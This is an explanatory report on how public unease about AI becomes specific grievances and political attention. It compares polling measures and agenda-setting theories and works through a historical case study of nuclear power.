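# How public concern about AI turns into specific grievances, and what nuclear power, genetic engineering and social media suggest about when political attention arrives

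## What concern, grievance and political attention mean, and how each is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, holding a conversation, recognizing faces or programming. Since late 2022, when such systems came into wide public use, pollsters in many countries have asked people how they feel about them, and many have said they are uneasy. Nuclear power, genetic engineering and social media also caused unease. Sociologists, political scientists and pollsters study how general unease becomes a complaint that a politician has to answer, but they sometimes use the same words to mean different things.

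### Five terms and one example

Concern is worry about a technology that a person reports when asked, whether or not the worry affects what they do. In an invented example from 2023, a pollster phones Ruth, a bookkeeper at a hardware store in a small American town, and asks how she feels about the spread of AI. She says she is more worried than excited. Her answer counts as concern even though she had not thought about AI that day, will not think about it the next, and does nothing differently because of it.

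Salience is how high an issue ranks for a person compared with other issues. In 2023, AI ranks below grocery prices, her mother's care and the state of the road to work for Ruth. Two years later, a company builds a data center (a large building full of computers that train AI or run AI and other online services) a mile from her house. The local paper covers it every week and the neighbors talk about little else. AI now ranks near the top for Ruth, though her opinion of it has hardly changed.

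Then Ruth's electricity bill goes up by thirty dollars a month, and she blames the owner of the data center. She now has a grievance, which is a complaint that names a particular harm and holds a particular party responsible for it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) gives a similar definition for the sociology of law, in which an injury becomes a grievance when the injured person blames somebody for it and believes that something might be done about it. Complaining about the weather, or perhaps inflation, does not qualify because nobody in particular is to blame, so Ruth's complaint about groceries is not a grievance. She may also be wrong about her electricity bill, since the utility may have raised its rates to replace old lines. Attribution, the link people draw between a harm and its supposed cause, can move them to act whether or not the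 link is correct.

Ruth phones the company and asks for money back. Felstiner and colleagues would call this a claim, because she is asking the party she blames. When that fails, she writes to the county commissioners and asks them to refuse a permit for a second building. Her letter is a policy demand, meaning a request that a public body take a specific action, such as a ban, a rule or compensation. "Somebody should do something about AI" is not a policy demand, because it doesn't specify an action for officials to take.

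Political attention is the time and effort that officials and candidates spend on an issue, seen in hearings, bills, campaign advertising and votes. The commissioners give the issue attention when they schedule a public hearing on the permit, and a candidate for the state legislature does so by filming an advertisement outside the site fence. Attention doesn't imply agreement, since the commissioners may sit through four hours of testimony and then grant the permit.

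Few people go through every stage, and not everyone goes through them in this order. Someone can have a grievance before taking an interest in AI, and a legislator can hold a hearing on a danger that no constituent has mentioned. Felstiner and colleagues thought that most cases end early because people do not see an experience as an injury, blame nobody, or complain to friends but never to the party at fault.

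### What each measure records

Researchers have seven common ways of getting at these things.

| Measure | What it records | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Agree-or-disagree or worry question | A person's view once a pollster has raised the topic | Concern |
| Closed issue list | Which of the pollster's topics a person picks or rates highly | Salience |
| Open "most important problem" question | The topic a person comes up with alone | Salience |
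| Exit poll | The reasons that people who voted give for their vote | Salience, among voters only |
| Count of bills and hearings | How often legislators formally take up a topic | Political attention |
| Ballot | How voters in one place decide one stated question | Policy demand |
| Lawsuit | One plaintiff's complaint against one defendant | Grievance |

The simplest of these methods is to name a topic and ask people for their view. The American polling company Gallup did this in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), which reported that seven in ten Americans opposed one nearby, and in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), which found that 27% of workers had that fear. Such answers show which side people take but little about how much the issue matters to them. The results also depend on which answers people can choose from. *What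 Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an official British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risk than benefit in AI, 14% saw more benefit than risk, and 43% thought the two were about equal. Counting only the first two groups would make pessimists look twice as common as optimists and leave out the largest group.

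The same review draws on a database of 189 studies of public opinion on AI. Of the questions in it, 88% asked what people know or believe, 4% how they feel and 7% what they do. This leaves little data on feelings and behavior for anyone interested in politics. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a person's lack of support for a use of AI does not clearly show how likely that attitude is to affect their political behavior.

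The form of a closed-list question strongly affects the result. If people rate each issue separately, several can come first at once. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the cost of living among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war with Iran. The economy, healthcare and the war led Gallup's pre-election ratings, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). When people must choose a single issue, far fewer stand out. In the Associated Press poll of voters in November 2026, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for every other subject, including AI (PBS News, *The economy and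 the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). The poll surveyed about 80,000 voters across all 50 states, so chance explains little of this result (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

Pollsters can also ask officials to choose from a list of issues. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they believed would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living was chosen by 93% of them, and AI or data centers by 6%. The poll measures staffers' beliefs rather than voters' priorities, but those beliefs can affect political attention because staff who think voters don't care about a subject have one less reason to spend a committee's time on it.

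A list also reminds people of issues they might not have named themselves. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it; without a list, 35% named it. The open question avoids this effect because it suggests no answers. George Gallup devised the standard version in the 1930s ("What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"), and pollsters have asked it hundreds of times since. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* describes a current American series that has put a close variant to 10,492 people since 2023. However, people skip open questions more often than multiple-choice ones, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*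 explains, and the answers depend on the wording.

An experiment on climate shows most clearly how much answers about the most important problem depend on the question's wording. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) reports a 2009 experiment that split 906 American adults at random among four wordings. Global warming or the environment was named by 1% of those asked about the country today, 7% of those asked about the world today and 14% of those asked about the world in the future. When people were asked about the most serious problem the world would face if nobody acted to stop it, 25% named global warming or the environment, more than named any other topic. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% under the first wording to 10% under the last. A telephone survey of 1,005 people found a similar rise in mentions of global warming or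 the environment, from 2% to 21%.

*Using A Split-ballot Survey to Explore the Robustness of the 'MIP' Question* (Min, Ghanem and Evatt, 2007), by contrast, found high correlations between versions of the question in a statewide survey. But those versions differed in whether people answered for society or for themselves, whether the pollster said "problem" or "issue", and the order of the questions. Yeager and colleagues changed the place and time the question asked about, and the time matters most for AI. Fear of catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is mostly fear of something that has not happened, so the usual wording puts it at a disadvantage against current problems such as electricity bills.

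More fundamentally, people who answer the open question by naming a problem are mixing two judgments, as Wlezien (2003) argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. One is how much they care about an issue (its importance, I), and the other is how far things are from what they want (its status as a problem, P). In Wlezien's model, they name the issue with the largest I × P. Suppose Ruth gives prices an importance of 0.5 and a problem score of 4, which makes 2.0, and AI an importance of 0.3 and a problem score of 8, which makes 2.4. She names AI. If groceries then become more expensive and the problem score for prices rises to 6, the product becomes 3.0 and she names prices. AI loses a mention in the poll even though her view of it has not changed. In American data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that more people named the economy when it weakened, as expected. Asking for the most important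 "issue" instead does not separate the two judgments. Jennings and Wlezien compared the two questions in Britain, found strikingly similar answers, and concluded that nobody yet has an effective measure of importance.

Exit polls seem closer to politics because they question people who have voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of American voters in November 2026, though not the most crucial issue. This is consistent with the Associated Press figures, because a voter can call several issues major factors. Most opponents of data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, but still voted mainly for Republicans. Older research gives reason for caution about stated motives. *New Measures of Issue Salience*, by Niemi and Bartels, used American election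 surveys from 1979 and 1980 and found that the issues people called important to them weighed no more heavily in their choice of candidate than other issues.

Researchers measure political attention by counting things such as media stories, hearings and bills. For a 1993 book, the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced attention to nuclear power, pesticides and other topics through more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings, according to *The Comparative Agendas Project* by Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman. The Policy Agendas Project's *Congressional Hearings* dataset (2025) now covers every hearing since 1946. These counts don't rely on anyone's memory. But a hearing takes little time and may lead nowhere, and a legislator can introduce a bill with no hope of passing it, so a rising count is evidence of interest but not of action.

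Ballots and lawsuits demand more of people than a phone call does. A ballot measure makes voters decide one question, sometimes with binding effect, but it covers only places where someone got the question on the ballot, and only the people who turn out. A lawsuit is the fullest record of a grievance because it puts the harm, the party blamed and the remedy sought in writing. Lawsuit counts are harder to interpret. Felstiner and colleagues say that litigation accounts for a tiny fraction of the events that could have led to it, and that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be "produced". A rise from five cases to fifty may mean that ten times as many people were injured, or that a few law firms found a legal theory that works.

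In one week of November 2026, Ruth might say that she strongly opposes the data center and tell an exit pollster that it was a major factor in her vote. She might also name prices as the country's most important problem, vote for her usual party and sue nobody. Her answers would all be honest, but an analyst who saw only the first two would call AI a powerful issue, and one who saw only the rest of the evidence would call it a minor one. Conversely, a man with no particular view of AI who finds his face in a fabricated video and sues its maker has a grievance but hardly any concern.

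Most of these measures are American, and some are harder to apply in other countries than others. Dreksler and colleagues drew mainly on data from North America and Europe, and note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States or Britain. They also found very few polls that put the same questions to representative samples over the years. One of the best was a monthly survey of a thousand people in Germany from 2020 to 2024. Counts of ballots and lawsuits are the hardest to apply elsewhere, because countries differ in who may call a vote and how easily a citizen can sue. A low count may reflect those rules more than the level of public concern.

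### Two claims to test

One claim about AI is that concern has moved from abstract danger, such as machines escaping human control, to specific complaints about electricity bills, lost jobs, faked pictures and children's chatbots. The claim is plausible, but comparing a 2023 poll about extinction with a 2026 vote on a data center would seem to confirm it even if concern had not changed, because the two measure different things. A fair test needs the same kind of evidence at both dates. It also has to allow that the complaints may have added to the older fear without replacing it.

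The other claim is that earlier technologies show when politicians start to respond. The measure here is the lag between an early public warning about a technology and a later stage of political attention. Its length depends on which warning and which stage the researcher chooses. For example, the time from the first scientist's warning to the first binding law may be many years longer than the time from the same warning to the first hearing.

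### AI in public life, late 2022 to late 2026

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 22, 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2, 2023: Hollywood screenwriters strike, with limits on AI among their demands.
- May 16, 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- May 30, 2023: AI scientists and executives sign a one-sentence warning about extinction.
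- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 1, 2023: Britain opens the first international AI safety summit.
- January 21, 2024: Voters in New Hampshire receive calls in a faked Biden voice.
- August 1, 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 29, 2024: California's governor vetoes a bill on catastrophic risk.
- October 2024: A Florida mother sues the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death.
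- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- May 19, 2025: Trump signs a federal law against posting intimate images without consent, AI fakes included.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 26, 2025: The parents of a California teenager sue OpenAI over his death.
- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs a safety law for the largest AI developers.
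- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- September 2026: New public warnings of extinction from AI.
- November 3, 2026: US midterm elections.

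## Theories of how unease becomes a complaint and then a public issue

No single theory covers the whole path from one person's unease to a new law. Sociologists of law have studied how people come to complain, psychologists have studied which risks alarm them, and political scientists have studied why officials take up an issue in one year and ignore it in another. The main theories date from 1972 to 1997 and were written with pollution, asbestos, crime and earthquakes in mind.

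### From an injury to a complaint

Felstiner and colleagues call the three steps toward a dispute naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means telling oneself that an experience has been an injury. Ruth blamed the owner of the data center for her electricity bill, and she made her claim when she phoned to ask for money back. A claim becomes a dispute if the other side refuses it, or delays so long that the claimant takes the delay for a refusal.

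Felstiner and colleagues use asbestosis, a lung disease, to show why naming matters. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years expected to have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. The researchers suspect that the amount of disputing in a society depends more on what people first see as an injury than on their later decisions.

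Daniel, an invented example, is a freelance illustrator who draws for school textbooks. Publishers sent him 40 commissions in 2022 and 22 in 2024, and he attributes the drop to a slow market. He does not know that his biggest client now makes most of its pictures with an image generator, software trained on millions of existing pictures to produce new ones from written descriptions. His case has stalled at naming and could stay there for years, because the publisher has no reason to tell him.

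Then he opens the new edition of a science book he once illustrated and finds pictures in a style close to his own that he did not draw. He concludes that he has lost work to a machine. He may still not reach the blaming stage if he decides that he should have learned the new tools himself. Felstiner and colleagues draw on attribution theory, a branch of psychology, to argue that people are more likely to see an experience as an injury, and to complain about it, if they blame somebody else, especially somebody who seems to have acted on purpose, than if they blame themselves.

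Whom Daniel blames depends partly on the story he hears about the cause. Deborah Stone, an American political scientist, sorted such stories into four kinds, which the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* summarizes as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Daniel could hear any of them:

- Accident: technology moved on, as it did for typesetters, and nobody is at fault.
- Neglect, which Stone treated as a form of inadvertent cause: the developer of the generator collected pictures from the web without asking what would happen to the people who drew them.
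- Mechanical cause: the publisher set up purchasing software that always picks the cheapest picture, and the software dropped him.
- Intent: the publisher knew that the generator could imitate him and switched to avoid his fee.

Daniel's income is the same in every version, but in the accident version he has nobody to complain to. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, make a similar point about the environment, that a condition becomes a public problem once people see other people rather than fate as its cause. If that is right, an old harm can quickly become an issue when a new story about its cause catches on, even though the harm has not changed.

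Stone's account is hard to test against history because historians usually identify the winning story after they know who won. Experiments avoid this problem. In the 1980s the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people different television reports on the same social problems. Viewers tended to hold the poor responsible for poverty after a report about one poor person, and society or the government responsible after a report on poverty in general. Stories do affect whom people blame, though not always as campaigners hope. A sympathetic report about Daniel alone might leave viewers thinking he should have retrained.

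Suppose Daniel blames the publisher and writes to ask for compensation. After two months without an answer, he takes the silence as a refusal and sees a lawyer. Felstiner and colleagues cite a study of American consumer complaints by Stewart Macaulay, in which the sums were usually small and lawyers typically persuaded clients that the problem was not serious, had no remedy or was not worth pursuing. In another study they cite, lawyers accepted the client's own objective in 67 of the 82 cases observed. Even a willing lawyer would change Daniel's complaint. He wanted his work back, but courts award only money for unintentional injuries, so the most he can win by suing over carelessness is a payment. If he gives up, he will not appear in any count of lawsuits.

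He may do better if he belongs to an illustrators' association. People who all know one another are more likely to respond collectively than people who know only the injured person, so the association could turn his complaint into a campaign. Publicity can have the same effect among strangers. When a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages after police strip-searched her following a routine traffic citation, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. On this theory, complaints follow injuries after an unpredictable delay and arrive in clusters.

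The theory is hard to test. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a commentary on this research, points out that the stages blur into each other, that surveys cannot record injuries people never noticed, and that people forget the disputes they avoided. In the best-known attempt, Richard Miller and Austin Sarat surveyed about 5,000 American households in 1980. Of every 1,000 grievances, most of them involving at least $1,000, 718 led to a claim, 449 to a dispute and about 50 to a court filing. Lawsuits were rare, as expected, but most people with a serious grievance did voice it. The survey could not cover people who, like Daniel before he opened the book, had not noticed an injury. According to the theory, many potential complaints are lost at this stage.

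### Why some risks alarm people who have not been hurt

Many people are uneasy about AI without having lost anything to it, and psychologists have studied why some risks alarm people they haven't harmed. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, summarized the main results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). People had rated 81 hazards, including bicycles, caffeine and nuclear reactor accidents, on 18 characteristics, and the ratings varied mostly along two dimensions. One was dread, which combines a lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, whereas experts' ratings of risk more closely followed the yearly number of deaths.

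People may therefore demand rules for a dreaded new technology before it has killed anyone, yet tolerate familiar hazards that kill people for decades. Catastrophic risk from AI would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, while losing a commission to AI would score low on dread. But Slovic's subjects rated hazards that a researcher had presented to them, so the ratings measure concern and are weak evidence of salience. Researchers have since tested experimentally whether people react less strongly to AI risks that are further in the future.

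Two later findings limit the theory. The two dimensions fit group averages much better than individual answers. When the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg analyzed individual answers, such characteristics explained only about a fifth of the differences in how much risk people saw. The number of dimensions also depends on what the researcher asks about. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995) had 68 university students rate 65 threats to natural environments on 30 scales, and found five dimensions.

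*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) addresses how alarm spreads, which laboratory ratings do not explain. It compares the process to a signal passing through a chain of scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of whom strengthens, weakens or edits it before sending it on. The editing can start with the experts. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under public pressure over chemicals in food and groundwater, focused its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide on those two routes. It knew that leaded gasoline was also releasing the chemical into the air, but journalists and politicians heard from the start about food and water.

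A signal grows, on this account, when coverage is heavy, experts argue in public, reports are dramatic and the words call up powerful images. People's reaction also depends on what they think the event reveals. A train crash may kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people believe they understand trains. A small accident in a genetics laboratory may cause much more alarm, because it suggests that nobody is in control and worse may follow. Alarm can also hurt bystanders. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of a contaminated soft cheese, its French rivals celebrated at first, but then worldwide sales of that type of cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter. Kasperson and colleagues also describe the opposite process, attenuation, which keeps interest low in well-documented hazards such as indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

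The weakness of this theory is that it can describe almost any outcome afterwards, as amplification if people reacted strongly and attenuation if they did not. It also needs a standard for judging whether a reaction is too strong or too weak. In the 1988 paper, Kasperson and colleagues use technical risk estimates as that standard, although they deny that any "true" risk exists apart from how people think about it. They also left open whether a full theory could predict public responses to new risks. In 1992, some of the same researchers tested the theory on 128 hazard events in the United States. The number of people exposed to a hazard explained public reactions better than the number it had killed or injured. This fits the theory but does not show when public reactions will occur.

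### How an issue gains and loses official attention

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem rises and falls in a regular pattern. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces long passages of his essay, which has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not.
2. Often after dramatic events, the public becomes alarmed and confident that society can soon solve the problem.
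3. People learn that a solution would be costly, and that millions of others benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some people become discouraged, some push the thought away and some get bored, while a newer issue takes over.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but agencies and programs from the second stage almost always survive.

Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They usually hurt a minority, often less than 15% of the population, and come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also not, or no longer, exciting to watch. Daniel's problem has all three features, because illustrators are few and cheap pictures suit nearly everyone else. Higher electricity bills in a region full of data centers fit less well, because almost every household pays them. Downs also wrote that conditions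 are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards. That was true of his examples, such as poverty and malnutrition in the United States, but need not be true of a technology that is still spreading.

Downs offered no data, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 times that the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. The environment had 67% of its changes in a single decade, compared with only 29% for natural resources, which had two separate peaks. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, as Downs would expect. That figure is shaky because it rests on only five areas, and one of them, education, peaked in the 1970s by the paper's own count.

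Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls on the most important problem. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve areas. Government activity peaked a decade later in four areas and earlier only in social welfare. Counts by decade cannot show whether officials took one year or nine to respond. The data on government activity show that institutions persist, but not that the public lost interest.

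Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, help answer that second question. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed the decade of polling after Downs wrote. It found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named unprompted, as he had predicted, but that support for environmental protection had held up. A later review, Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, found that concern had become nearly universal even as most Americans turned their attention elsewhere.

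His cycle also doesn't explain why officials act when they do. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, addressed this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. He described three mostly independent streams. The first is problems that officials have noticed, the second is proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years, and the third is politics, meaning elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. Action becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short opening, which he called a policy window. For Daniel's association, this might mean that new figures on illustrators' incomes appear just as a sympathetic majority takes office, and that the association's lawyers have already drafted a licensing bill. A year later, the association might not find a sponsor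 for the same bill.

Some policy windows open on a schedule, such as those created by elections, budgets or laws due for renewal, so Kingdon's theory is one of the few here that can point to likely dates. The federal crime law of 1968 seems to have passed during a policy window. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) report in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it the most important problem and the number of congressional hearings on it rose together, then diverged after 1968. Real federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972. The researchers could not tell which of the three trends had driven the others, and Kingdon's framework does not settle that either. Others have applied the framework hundreds of times, but mostly to cases in which policy changed, where it is easy to find a window.

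A disaster sometimes opens a window for policy change. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or capable of great harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Because nobody has had time to prepare, groups that usually lose can be heard before their opponents organize. Organized groups do most to determine what comes of the attention. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss better policy because scientists and engineers had proposals ready, whereas hearings after hurricanes dwelt more on relief for the victims.

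Such attention often fades. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who observed that coverage surges after a shooting and then falls unless new events or a fight between the parties keep it going. In any case, an illustrator's falling income is not a focusing event, because it happens gradually.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium deals with both long periods of stability and sudden changes in policy. Governments can attend to only a few things at once, so they leave most subjects to small circles of specialists in agencies, committees and industry. A circle has a "policy monopoly" when it alone makes policy on a subject and the public accepts a favorable image of its work. While outsiders stay indifferent, policy changes in small steps. If the image turns bad, outsiders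 step in, their involvement draws in others, and policy may change more in a few years than it had in decades. The newcomers often rewrite the rules and set up institutions that outlast public interest.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, Baumgartner and Jones give pesticides and nuclear power as examples of technologies whose public image turned bad. In 1957 federal agriculture officials were confident enough in pesticides to spray nearly the whole South from the air to wipe out the fire ant. Two decades later the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

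Opponents of a monopoly in the United States have many places to challenge it, and a group that loses in one can try another. If Daniel's association fails in court, it can ask a state legislature for a labeling law or ask school boards not to buy books with generated pictures. But moving a dispute can backfire. After immigrant-rights groups in Europe won cases in national courts, their opponents took the question to the European Union and weakened the effect of those victories, according to research by Virginie Guiraudon that Baumgartner and colleagues review.

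Budgets offer a numerical test. If governments adjusted smoothly to circumstances, yearly changes in spending would form a bell curve, with many moderate changes and very few huge ones. Baumgartner and colleagues examined 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003 and found many more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than a bell curve would have. Studies of Britain, Denmark, Germany, France and Belgium found the same pattern. This is good evidence that policy stays nearly the same and then changes abruptly, in centralized countries as well as in the United States. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since a war or recession can change a budget abruptly without any change in the policy's image.

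Baumgartner and colleagues also find that hearings, press coverage and new bills change more smoothly than laws and budgets do, because passing a law requires agreement from more people. A long rise in hearings without a new law therefore doesn't show that attention has failed, since resistance may weaken later. But they concede that nobody can foresee when a burst of change will come or how it will end.

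*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, describes a dilemma that shows the drawback of waiting for the burst. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. For example, in the early 1900s a British royal commission on the motor car thought that the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge's advice was to worry less about forecasting and to choose technologies that people can alter later.

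His dilemma helps explain Downs's third stage, because the cost that discourages the public grew while people were paying no attention. But knowing about a harm does not always lead to prompt action. Health experts warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, and the United States did not begin to phase it out until the 1970s.

### Where the theories disagree about timing

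| Theory | What it predicts about timing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming, blaming, claiming | Complaints trail injuries, then arrive in clusters after a publicized case | Complaints that rise and fall in step with injuries |
| Causal stories | A harm becomes an issue soon after people find somebody to blame | An issue that rises while most people still call the harm bad luck |
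| Dread and unfamiliarity | Demands for rules precede deaths if a risk is new and dreaded | A new and dreaded risk that leaves people calm |
| Social amplification | Reaction follows publicity and what an event seems to reveal | Reaction that closely tracks deaths and injuries |
| Issue-attention cycle | Attention fades with the problem unsolved, but institutions stay | Decades of high attention to a minority's problem |
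| Three streams | Action comes in a short window, sometimes on a known date | Major laws with no ready proposal or no political support |
| Focusing events | Attention jumps within days or weeks of a disaster | Disasters that leave the agenda unchanged even where groups are organized |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Long stability, a burst, then lasting new institutions | Steady, moderate change, or institutions that disappear with attention |
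| Collingridge's dilemma | Demands for change come once change is expensive | Harms that become plain late and are still cheap to fix |

Downs expected public attention to fade, but he also expected institutions to last, as the punctuated-equilibrium school does. The two accounts therefore disagree less than people often suppose. They differ more over the public mood in which governments build those institutions. Downs had in mind programs that an alarmed public demands. Baumgartner and Jones found that governments also build institutions while the public is enthusiastic about a new technology, and that these institutions protect the industry for decades. A new AI agency that outlived public interest would fit both accounts. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know whether alarm or enthusiasm produced the agency, and whose side it took afterwards.

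A deeper disagreement is whether change needs a visible event. Birkland argues that weak groups get their chance from a disaster. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a sandpile, where a landslide can follow either a single blow or the slow addition of grains. Some complaints about AI come with an event, such as a death after conversations with a chatbot, while others build up gradually, such as those about lost commissions. Birkland's account fits better if only complaints with events reach legislatures, and the sandpile account fits better if job losses also get there without any single shock.

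These theories are least useful for predicting the lag between public concern and political attention. Kingdon identifies some occasions when action is more likely, and the others describe an order or a pattern but not how many years it takes. None of them therefore gives a reason to expect that a short lag for one technology will be the same length for the next.

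## Historical case: nuclear power

Public fear of atomic energy is older than the first nuclear power station. Most people first heard of atomic energy when American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, eight years before President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a program to spread its civilian uses. *The two faces of nuclear energy*, a review of American polls from the Council for Energy Awareness, an industry body, finds images of both promise and danger from the 1940s onward. For a while the promise was stronger. Baumgartner and Jones describe Americans as convinced in 1955 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter", and just as convinced two decades later that it was dangerous.

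### From fallout to particular plants

The first specific complaints were about bomb tests. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died six months later. Scientists then found strontium-90, a product of the tests that collects in bone much as calcium does, in cows' milk and children's teeth. Parents could now name a harm, blame governments for it and ask for an end to testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop exploding bombs in the atmosphere.

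Reactors escaped most of the blame, and historians usually date awareness of their dangers to the 1970s. Nehring (2004) finds that view too simple in *Cold War, Apocalypse and Peaceful Atoms*, a study of British and West German campaigns against nuclear weapons.

A dispute in California extended the fear of fallout to a power plant. In the early 1960s the utility Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, on a headland close to the San Andreas Fault. Residents first objected to losing the view, the fishing and a site for marine research, and campaigners later took up radiation. On Memorial Day in 1963 they released about 1,500 balloons from the headland, with notes asking finders to imagine each one as a radioactive particle such as strontium-90. A geologist also found a fault running through the pit the company had dug for the reactor. In October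 1964 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and licensed nuclear power, expressed doubts about the site, and the company withdrew. The fault was probably the deciding factor, although the balloons drew the publicity.

Few local disputes over nuclear plants involved an objection as dramatic as a mushroom cloud. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, opposition in the 1960s came mainly from environmentalists who worried that plants would warm the streams they used for cooling. Questions about radioactive waste came later. Warm water was a more modest complaint, but it had a known source and a law that applied to it.

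### Courts, Congress and ballots

The National Environmental Policy Act had required federal agencies since 1970 to study the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission complied grudgingly, letting its licensing boards ignore effects other than radiation unless somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the commission in a federal appeals court and won in July 1971. The court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental harm itself, at every stage, whether or not anyone complained. The commission did not appeal, and it issued hardly any licenses for about a year and a half while it rewrote its procedures. A complaint about one bay therefore delayed plants across the country, without the judges having to decide whether any reactor was safe.

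By then the commission's double role was itself a grievance. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some of its engineers voiced doubts about the emergency cooling systems it had approved. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave plant licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency. The congressional committee that had overseen and defended the program lost its powers soon afterwards.

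Baumgartner and Jones describe nuclear power's loss of political support as the collapse of a policy monopoly. They sorted magazine articles and congressional hearings on nuclear power by whether their tone was favorable. Critical articles overtook favorable ones around the end of the 1960s. Hearings became more frequent and more hostile, and spread to committees that had never dealt with the subject. Both the press and Congress had turned critical roughly a decade before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is usually given as the cause. But the analysis compares trends over time, a method Baumgartner and Jones describe as simple, and it cannot establish that hostile articles caused hostile hearings. Engineers' doubts and the new environmental law could have produced both.

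Voters were slower to turn against nuclear power. In June 1976 Californians rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. The measure would have cut back existing plants and blocked new ones unless the legislature was satisfied about safety and waste. Similar measures failed in six other states that November. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports a 1976 survey in which 48% of Americans favored building more plants and 31% opposed it.

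Narrower measures fared better than the defeated initiatives. Days before the California vote, the state legislature passed a milder law that barred new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste, partly to weaken support for the initiative. The law kept new reactors out of the state for decades. That November, Missouri voters approved a measure that did not mention radiation but forbade utilities to charge customers for power plants still under construction. Two years later Montana, which had rejected a safety initiative in 1976, passed one that required a public vote on any new plant. Voters who would not oppose nuclear power in general were willing to oppose paying for it early or having no say over new plants.

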